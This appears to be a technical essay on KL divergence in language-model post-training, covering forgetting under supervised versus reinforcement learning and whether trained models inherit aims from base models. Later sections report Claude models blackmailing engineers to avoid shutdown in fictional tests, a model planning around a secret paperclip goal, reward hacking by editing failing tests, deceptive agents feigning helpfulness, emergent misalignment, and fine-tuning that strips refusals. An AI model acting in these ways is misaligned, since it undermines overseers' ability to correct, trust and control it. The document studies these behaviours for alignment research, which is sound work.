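*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* directly compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using each to train the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then measured each trained model's KL divergence from the base model on MATH-500 and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

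| Training | Nats per token, MATH-500 | Nats per token, IFEval | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.372 | 0.283 | 77.2–85.0% | 41.4–42.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 87.8% | 70.0% |

The accuracy ranges cover two fine-tuned models, one that learned from solutions with long reasoning and one that learned from solutions without it.

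Per token, supervised fine-tuning moved the model 4.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did on mathematics and 15 times as far on IFEval. Neither kind of training used IFEval's instructions, yet the fine-tuned models lost more than a third of their accuracy there, while the model trained with reinforcement learning lost none.

*Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-32B. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's predictions at many more positions than DAPO did, and the changes stayed large throughout the response.

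### Divergence on the new task predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why fine-tuned models lose earlier abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for others. They tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

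At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost far more. The difference was largest for mathematics. Lambert describes a more extreme case from another team. A model learned to navigate streets by compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 percent.

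To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller version of the problem. They pretrained a simple network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, so every even digit was a correct answer for an even one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Over hundreds of runs, a curve based on the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71 percent.

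These figures use the divergence with the base model first, the reverse of the usual order in preference training. In that order, the divergence becomes large when a policy stops giving answers the base model used to give. The usual order did almost as well in the digit experiment, explaining 93 percent of the variation. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 percent.

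The digit task also shows how two equally accurate models can differ in divergence. Suppose the pretrained network spreads its probability evenly over the five even digits whenever the input is an even digit. Its answers for these inputs are always correct, so it needs no divergence. If the training label for every even digit is "0", the network moves 1.61 nats in the usual order without improving its accuracy. If the labels are split evenly between "0" and "4", it moves 0.92 nats.

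Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The choice of training examples therefore mattered more in these experiments than the choice between the two methods.

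The team plots the language models' divergences without listing their values, so their sizes in nats aren't available. The team also measured the difference another way, by comparing how the trained models and the original model internally represent unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity score, which is 1 when the representations match, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

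### Why learning from its own samples moves a model less

Reinforcement learning could produce a smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning because the policy learns from its own responses, or because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors by training on the science questions with four methods.

| Method | Source of the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Divergence at the same accuracy |
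|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy | Yes | Smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The policy | No | Smaller |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Larger |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | Larger |

The difference came from the source of the responses. 1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own correct answers, behaved much like GRPO.

The training objectives help explain this. Lambert derives that the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training data. This minimum doesn't depend on the starting model. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model has just produced, so a response it almost never gives is unlikely to become common.

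Suppose a base model solves a problem by one method in 60 percent of attempts and by a second method in 20 percent, and nearly all its other attempts are wrong. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio between the two methods moves the model 0.22 nats, and it then always solves the problem. Now suppose the examples for supervised fine-tuning all use a third method, which the base model uses once in 1,000 attempts. A model that learns to use this method every time also always solves the problem, but it moves 6.9 nats.

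Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a family of policies with a simple geometric structure, which neural networks generally lack. The result can fail, as in Dymetman's small experiment, where training settled on a few correct answers and dropped the rest. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same reward. Reinforcement learning thus tends to move a model less than training it to imitate another model's text does, but more than necessary.

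Preference training with PPO also trains the model on its own responses, so it probably moves the model less than the supervised fine-tuning before it. The word-overlap figures from Stiennon and colleagues also suggest this. This reasoning doesn't apply to DPO when it uses stored responses from other models, as SimPO did here.

### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a short argument for removing the KL penalty. Preference training aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to reason at length can move far from it, so the team considers the penalty unnecessary for reasoning training. The paper reports no measured divergence to support this.

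The system's reward also removes one reason for a penalty. A program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise, so there is no reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. Lambert writes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization.

A fixed penalty is also a problem for long responses. DAPO allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens. If a policy diverges from the reference model by only 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token solution is 100 nats. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for short summaries, the penalty would be 5 points. A correct answer scores only 2 points more than a wrong one, so the policy would get a higher total reward by staying close to the reference model and getting the problem wrong.

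A much smaller β avoids this. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* uses 0.0001, which would subtract 0.01 points in the same example. The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. Its starting model could already write long, coherent reasoning, and a small penalty kept training stable and the responses varied. But the team still had to reset the reference model periodically.

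*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for those resets. It constructs a problem in which a basic reinforcement learning method with a fixed reference model needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the optimum. With resets, a version of PPO needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³. The problem is deliberately difficult, so resets may help much less in ordinary training.

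By 2026, several developers had dropped the penalty for models that use tools over many steps. Lambert gives GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models as examples. When his team trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. The main concern in such training is now a different divergence, between the policy being updated and the slightly different version that generated the responses.

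Removing the penalty does not necessarily make the divergence grow without limit. Lambert shows training curves for OLMo-2-7B, which went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning with β set to zero. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this shape healthy but does not give a value for the divergence. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw the divergence keep growing when they trained without a penalty against a reward model.

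One possible reason is that a pass-or-fail reward can stop providing a signal. GRPO compares several responses to the same problem, and if all are correct or all are wrong, it makes no update from that problem. A reward model almost always scores some responses higher than others, so training with one keeps changing the policy.

### From nats per token to nats per response

The per-token figures for Qwen3-14B look small, but they add up quickly over long responses. The next table multiplies them by three response lengths.

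| Training and test | Nats per token | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, IFEval | 0.019 | 10 | 95 | 380 |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 0.084 | 42 | 420 | 1,680 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, IFEval | 0.283 | 142 | 1,415 | 5,660 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, MATH-500 | 0.372 | 186 | 1,860 | 7,440 |

Whether preference training moves a model further than reasoning training depends on whether the distance is measured per token or per response. Ziegler and colleagues' style models moved 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token, at least three times as far as Qwen3-14B did when trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. But their continuations were 24 tokens long, so the total was only 6 to 10 nats. A reasoning model that moves 0.084 nats per token passes 10 nats after about 120 tokens. After about 1,200 tokens, it passes 100 nats, which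 Anthropic gave as a typical upper figure for its chat assistants.

These totals are rough because the average divergence per token may change as responses get longer. If most of the divergence occurs in the opening, multiplying a short response's average by a larger number of tokens overstates the total.

The models that Wang and colleagues trained may have moved much less, since they changed mainly in their openings, and that change amounts to at least about 1 nat. But Olmo's responses averaged 6,700 tokens when they began with the opening that training favored, so even 0.001 nats per token would add almost 7 nats.

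The divergence in reasoning runs therefore probably ranges from a few nats per response to several hundred. The earlier rough estimate for DAPO, about 100 nats over 280 changed tokens, is within this range. Some of this divergence can come from making hundreds of steps reliable, which can take dozens of nats and which short responses don't need.

### How little later training can undo earlier gains

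Developers often fine-tune a model again after preference training, to adapt it to a particular use. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how far this moves a model and how it affects the earlier training. They used reinforcement learning to train Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on harmless ones. They then fine-tuned these models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a wide range of settings and no penalty on divergence.

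Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of those versions, and at around that distance helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. The team also sampled 48 combinations of settings for Mistral, using either GSM8K or Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Most of these runs moved the model between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

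At 0.3 nats, a typical token is only about 1.35 times as likely under the new model as under the old one. But over a 300-token reply, 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token adds up to between 6 and 90 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task can therefore move a model about as far as preference training did in the published runs.

Undoing refusals takes even less divergence. Suppose a safety-trained model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and later training lowers this to 50 percent. By the two-outcome bound, the minimum divergence is 1.6 nats. Over a 100-token reply, that is 0.016 nats per token, below the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues observed. Most of their runs therefore moved far enough to remove much of a model's safety training, though whether they did depends on the direction of the change.

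Larger models kept more of both scores in these tests. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when they fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. Their larger models started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping those abilities. The two results measure different things, since Sabbaghi and colleagues compared models at the same divergence, while Shenfeld and colleagues compared them at the same accuracy on the new task.

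Sabbaghi and colleagues also propose a training method, FRPO, that prepares a model for later changes. It aims for a high reward even under the worst policy within ρ nats of the trained one. When ρ is small, that worst average reward is approximately

average reward − (standard deviation of reward) · √(2ρ).

The earlier square-root ceiling on gains applies here to losses. A model's reward can fall less when its responses all earn similar rewards, so FRPO gives extra weight to the model's worst responses.

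The strength of this weighting depends on ρ, which the derivation defines for whole responses, but the team chose the setting using ρ's per-token range of 0.02 to 0.3. For 100-token responses, applying the formula to whole responses would give a setting ten times smaller. The setting near 0.2 worked well in the experiments, but this is weak evidence for the formula.

In a test on mathematics and programming, FRPO reduced the mathematical accuracy a model lost during later fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning first raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.6 to about 73 percent. Fine-tuning on programming examples then lowered the model trained without FRPO to 42.3 percent, well below its accuracy before reinforcement learning, while the best FRPO model fell only to 64.5 percent. Both models then scored about 62 percent on a programming benchmark, so the FRPO model did not retain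 more mathematical ability by learning less programming.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. A common test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The reasoning is that if the base model solves a problem in one of many attempts, training did not have to teach it the solution.

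*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence for this view. During reinforcement learning, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but pass@256 fell steadily. The model became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 did not preserve the range in this test, as single-attempt success stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

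A model can lose the ability to solve a problem while diverging very little from its base model. If the base model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. A policy that never solves the problem can diverge from the base model by as little as 0.02 nats.

The two-outcome bound also shows that pass@256 can miss solutions the base model already produces on rare occasions. Making a solution certain takes 5.5 nats if the base model produces it once in 256 attempts, and 13.8 nats if it produces it once in a million. In the second case, 256 attempts would almost always fail, so the solution would look like a new ability after training. Even the short summarization runs move the model far enough to cover 13.8 nats.

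The experiments with openings provide stronger evidence that existing abilities can explain a gain. Forcing Olmo to begin with the opening that Wang and colleagues selected is equivalent to moving it 2.0 nats from the base model, and the figure for Qwen is 3.2 nats. On MATH-500, this was enough to match the models trained with reinforcement learning. Editing Olmo's weights to make the opening more likely had a similar effect.

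In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) argue that the gains from reinforcement learning go beyond sharpening. They define sharpening as making the base model's most likely responses even more likely, without checking whether those responses are correct. They used the same reinforcement learning code to train some models to sharpen and others to solve mathematics problems.

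Sharpening sometimes worked well on easier problems. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for correct answers raised its MATH-500 score from 58.3 to 66.9 percent, while beam search, which looks for highly likely responses without changing the model, reached 69.2 percent. But training the model to sharpen was unstable. Its accuracy reached 63.5 percent and then fell to 19.6 percent, because every added token makes a response less likely, so the training favored very short answers.

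On harder competition problems, beam search with the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did worse than ordinary sampling. Training for correct answers gave the best results. It also raised pass@k, which it had not done in the study that supports the opposite view. Weakening the KL penalty improved accuracy and stability.

These results show that confidence alone doesn't explain the gains. They don't establish whether training taught the models new solutions, because a policy can also become more accurate by favoring correct answers that were unlikely under the base model. Many people who say that training only brings out existing abilities would call this sharpening, though Mittal and colleagues would not.

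The total divergence doesn't show whether training added ability either. A policy that always writes the base model's most likely response adds no ability, but if that response has 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the policy is 103 nats from the base model. A solution can also look new when the divergence is small, as in the one-in-a-million case.

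## Does a small divergence mean that the model's aims come from the base model?

No, a small divergence only narrows down where the aims could have come from. It means that the base model would occasionally write the kind of response that the trained model usually writes, but the base model may not have had the trained model's aims. An aim here is a tendency to bring about a certain outcome in many different situations. Divergence compares the two models one prompt at a time and then averages the results, so training can introduce a consistent tendency while the divergence on each prompt stays small.

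### The selection argument

The ideal result of penalized training only reweights responses that the base model could already give. The argument for inheritance extends this from responses to aims, and it needs four premises:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of authors and characters, each with some probability given the text so far.
2. Preference training makes some of these characters more likely and others less likely, but creates no new ones.
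3. The trained model is still a predictor of text. It writes what the favored character would write and has no aims apart from that character's.
4. The favored character was reasonably likely before training.

If all four are true, an assistant's aims, good or bad, belong to a character that the base model learned from its training data.

A measured divergence is evidence only for the fourth premise. Suppose a trained model always writes as one character and has a divergence of 10 nats from its reference model. By the two-outcome bound, the reference model's probability of writing as that character, geometrically averaged over prompts, was at least 1 in 22,000. At 100 nats, the bound falls to about 1 in 10^43, which rules out practically nothing. The reference model is also usually a fine-tuned model, so even a small divergence shows only that the fine-tuned model could already write as that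 character, not that the base model could.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat the second and third premises as one hypothesis, that reinforcement learning from human feedback conditions a predictive model much as a prompt would. They call this plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis is true, developers can make a model safe by choosing the right condition. But if training has produced an agent, there is no reason to expect that changing the condition would make it drop its goal.

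Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty might help make the hypothesis true, because Korbak and colleagues showed that ideal penalized training is a Bayesian update of the base model. Stopping training early may work about as well. But real training often settles on a few high-reward responses and drops others that are equally good, which the ideal update would not do. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint that trained models may depart from the ideal in other ways too.

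*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the most developed version of the argument. It calls the character that answers users the Assistant. Under the *persona selection model*, pretraining leaves the language model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. After that, each training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted its response and takes weight from the others. The result is a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single fixed one.

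This version is weaker than the four premises. It allows that training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's tools, which no character in the pretraining data could have known. It also leaves open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does.

Some evidence for inheritance comes from features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to particular concepts. Most features found in a base model still work after later training. In versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful, one feature influenced the harmful behavior especially strongly. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

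In the most vivid case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged it. The stated goal almost certainly came from pretraining. But the prompt had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, and the model's visible answer was harmless, so this case shows little about what the model would pursue.

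### Where selection falls short

Marks and colleagues also report evidence against the strict view that training only conditions a predictor. In their prompts, a user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to give the model, and stops just before giving the result. In one prompt, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such prompts, it tended to favor the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability.

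Here the model was completing the user's words, which its later training hadn't taught it to do. A pure predictor should not assign extra probability to coin flips that favor the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, in which case the preference would still come from the character. Even so, they consider the strict view somewhat too strong.

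The coin tosses also show how little divergence a new preference needs. If the base model gives heads and tails equal probability, the shift on the dice prompt is a divergence of about 0.63 nats, and no preference between two equally likely words can produce more than 0.69. Both words were ordinary continuations for the base model, but it did not consistently choose the one for the better task across prompts. A model without preferences would pick the better task on all 50 prompts about once in 10^15 tries, but a model that always did so would average only 0.69 nats per prompt.

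The evidence on models' internal features and abilities is also mixed. Some features appear only after later training, though they made up under 1 percent of the features in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. Many of them relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, while small models in another seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

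An aim can also come from how a model switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it could answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would not be lying, but the system would still withhold what Alice knows. If Bob already wrote a tenth of the responses on that topic, always answering as Bob would add 2.3 nats of divergence on the Olympics and none on other topics. Similarly, training for user engagement could teach a model to pick whichever character holds a given user's attention, even if no single character aims to keep users engaged.

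Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. To predict people, a base model needs some machinery for planning. Training could remove the rest of the character and use that machinery directly to choose the model's actions. Training might also favor an agent with a simple goal that can work out what is rewarded, because the right kind of helpful character might be more complicated to represent. Such an agent might write the same responses as a sincere character on every training prompt, in which case its measured divergence would be the same.

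Even if training only selects characters, the reward may not determine which one it selects. A sincerely helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful can both produce highly rated responses. Suppose the reference model writes as a sincere helper 9 percent of the time and as a pretender 1 percent, and both earn the same reward. Ideal training that removes everything else moves the model 2.3 nats and leaves the sincere helper at 90 percent and the pretender at 10. The 9-to-1 odds between them are inherited unchanged from the reference model. Real training might instead settle on either one.

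Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to make the selected condition clearer. A person estimates the probability that a response has some property, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. When β is 1, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by the estimate, which is ordinary conditioning on the person's judgment.

### Does staying close rule out strange solutions?

The hopeful use of the selection argument is about how a model pursues a goal. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, begins with a thought experiment in which someone whose mother is in a burning building asks a device that can bring about any outcome to get her out. The device blows up the building and throws her body clear. The post suggests that this kind of failure was very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and is fairly uncommon in language models, and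 asks whether training methods explain the difference.

The post's answer is that reinforcement learning methods have increasingly limited how much each update can change the probabilities of a model's actions. A model trained this way would generally not blow up the building, even if it expected a high reward, unless similar strategies had worked for it before. According to the post, this should make such failures less likely but not eliminate them, and the limit would ideally apply to changes in outcomes rather than actions.

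Most of the methods the post reviews limit each update relative to the policy just before it. This prevents sudden jumps, but many small updates can still move the model far from its base, as happened in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty. The post describes DPO in the same way, although DPO measures change from a fixed reference model.

In a less hopeful reply to the post, a commenter argues that the KL penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It keeps a model from writing gibberish and, if strong enough, forces it to write natural English, but it does little to restrain long-term plans or preferences. A model could still write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

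Neither side offers measurements, but the two-outcome bound helps us judge between them. A limit on total divergence applies to plans as well as sentences. If the base model would blow up the building once in 10^13 responses, always doing so takes a divergence of 30 nats. But an average of 10 nats would still allow that choice in about 36 percent of responses. Reward hacking is usually much more ordinary. If the base model edits a failing test instead of fixing the program once in 1,000 attempts, always doing so takes only 6.9 nats.

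The reply is also right that a plan can become more likely as the text goes on. Once the first paragraphs have made the shortcut look reasonable, the base model may give the rest a high probability, and the later steps then add almost nothing to the divergence. A penalty on the divergence can therefore prevent plans that are extremely unlikely under the base model, but it gives little protection against bad plans that people often describe. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, even a tiny divergence can allow a huge reward with no real improvement.

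### Close to the model but far from people

The hopeful argument also assumes that staying near the base model means staying near human behavior. Cohen and colleagues disagree. They can accept that training only amplifies what the base model might do, because their concern is that the base model might do things that people would not.

Pretraining keeps the divergence of human text from the model small, with human text as the first argument. This ensures that the model gives a reasonable probability to whatever people write, but it does much less to stop the model from giving some probability to things that nobody writes.

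Suppose people never stay silent in a certain situation, but the base model gives silence a probability of 1 in 1,000. The human distribution is 0.001 nats from the base model. A policy that stays silent 10 percent of the time is 0.37 nats from the base model, but its divergence from the human distribution is infinite because it sometimes does something that people never do. A policy can therefore be close to a base model that closely matches people and still diverge greatly from people.

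The theorem about an ideal Bayesian predictor that imitates people also puts an upper bound on how far a policy must move from that predictor to earn nearly the highest achievable reward once something unprecedented happens. The bound depends on a constant plus the lengths of three computer programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognizes the unprecedented event, and one that computes a number from the target reward and the probability of the events so far. The bound can be small if the reward and the event are simple, and it doesn't grow with the time the policy then has to act.

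Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as human data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A developer who collected far more data could therefore permit only slightly more divergence.

The theorem's main weakness is still that real networks aren't ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen and colleagues reply that pretraining minimizes the same divergence a Bayesian predictor would, and point to their experiment with the silent teacher.

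They had first tried an ordinary fixed penalty, but it no longer restrained the policy once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. A stronger penalty kept the policy from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the network so that no policy could exceed it. They trained three policies with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

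| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11% | 4% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 18% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The extra 10 nats made the teacher simpler and worse. This supports the claim that training amplifies simple behavior in a base model, but the evidence comes from one model with one crude reward, and the result was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

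Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of human behavior is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people it imitates. A small divergence would then give the assurance that the hopeful argument needs. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

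### Ten nats and ten thousand bits

Nats per response don't measure how much a model learned from people, so a small figure doesn't show that most of its aims come from pretraining. To train a model to write cheerful fiction, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so the labels contained at most 10,000 bits, or about 6,900 nats. The policy moved 10 nats per response from the base model.

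The 10,000 bits are an upper limit on what the policy could have learned about the labelers' preferences over the whole run, while the 14.4 bits measure how far it moved on a single response. Over the 1,024 excerpts in the final test, 10 nats each would add up to about 14,800 bits, which is more than the labels contain. The total can exceed that limit because the policy can apply one general preference to every excerpt.

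The amount of information a model learns in training can be large while its divergence from the base model is small, or the other way around. Suppose a base model apologizes in 10 percent of its responses to any prompt. A single bit could specify whether the trained model should always apologize or keep the old rate, yet always apologizing requires a divergence of 2.3 nats on every prompt. Now suppose a model memorizes random yes-or-no answers to 10,000 questions on which its base model was evenly split. It has learned 10,000 bits, but its divergence is only 0.69 nats per response.

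The labels probably carried much less than 10,000 bits of new information, because labelers disagree with one another and anyone who reads English could predict many of their choices. The reward model was also a copy of the language model, so it didn't have to learn from 5,000 labels what cheerful writing looks like. It mainly had to learn which quality people wanted, among those it could already recognize.

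Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also count the bits that preference data can supply. They study an agent that maximizes a proxy reward based only on outcomes. The proxy can't contain more bits of information about the designer's true preferences than there are in the data used to build it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent would avoid catastrophe only if the proxy contained an impractically large amount of this information.

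Their agent knows its environment and chooses whichever policy earns the most proxy reward, with no base model to stay near, so the theorem isn't directly about whether a trained model inherits its base model's aims. They do find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes, which is roughly what developers hope a KL penalty will do. But their harmless starting point is a policy with no information about the world, such as a random network that makes a robot fall over. A base model has learned a great deal about the world, so it can't be assumed harmless for the same reason.

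Their result supports the case for inheritance in one respect. If a few thousand labels can't specify everything people care about, any good judgment a trained assistant shows on matters the labels don't cover must come largely from elsewhere, most obviously from pretraining.

Neither the number of bits nor the number of nats measures a change in a model's aims. Developers could train one policy to make every story cheerful, then reverse every label to train another that makes every story gloomy. Both could be 10 nats from the same reference model, and the number of bits might also be the same, even though their aims would be opposite. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimized a policy, and that warning applies even more strongly to comparing two policies' aims.

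### Small amounts of training with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is a more direct test of how far the effects of a small change in training can spread. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and it then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. The effect can appear even when researchers train only a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two vectors to one of the network's weight matrices. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

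Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. The persona account easily explains their results. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious. If the user in each example asks for insecure code, the same responses are no longer evidence of malice, and Marks and colleagues report that the broad effect goes away. So what a model learns from a response depends on what the response implies about its author, which a divergence in nats doesn't measure.

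Evidence also suggests that the original model shapes the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings, they could predict how well aligned the models' answers to individual questions would be after it. Recordings from both pretrained and instruction-tuned models gave useful predictions. This fits the idea that narrow training brings out tendencies the model already has, though predicting answers from earlier activity doesn't show that the model already had the aim itself.

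*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the divergence in nats. It fine-tuned three models, one each on medical, financial and sports data, and gave each 168 prompts from other subjects. Between 27 and 35 percent of the responses were misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of a misaligned response relative to an aligned one by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 on 50 pairs of responses and 0.29 on another ten. These shifts can't substitute for a KL divergence, which would average over each model's own responses, but the responses in the pairs were fixed in advance and came from the medical model. The 50 pairs were also hand-picked.

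Other results suggest that emergent misalignment is less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. This suggests that the broad change often comes from training longer than the task requires.

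*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but mostly because of differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A model whose broad behavior flips this easily probably hasn't acquired a stable new aim.

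### Good behavior spreads unevenly too

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem of how to make good behavior spread. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In scenarios where the model acted on its own using tools, it seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

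Two results are good evidence that a model inherits aims from its base model in situations that preference training didn't cover. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar dilemmas.

The team then compared several kinds of training examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in scenarios very like the test reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Three million tokens of quite different examples, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test.

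Kutasov and colleagues report these results as rates of misbehavior and amounts of training data, and the studies of emergent misalignment above also report rates. The two-outcome bound can convert such rates into the minimum divergence each change requires.

| Change in behavior | Before | After | Minimum nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude favors the coin toss it prefers | 50%* | 99% | 0.63 |
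| Harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning | 1%* | 27–35% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Misbehavior after examples of good conduct | 22% | 15% | 0.02 |
| Misbehavior after examples with reasons | 22% | 3% | 0.15 |

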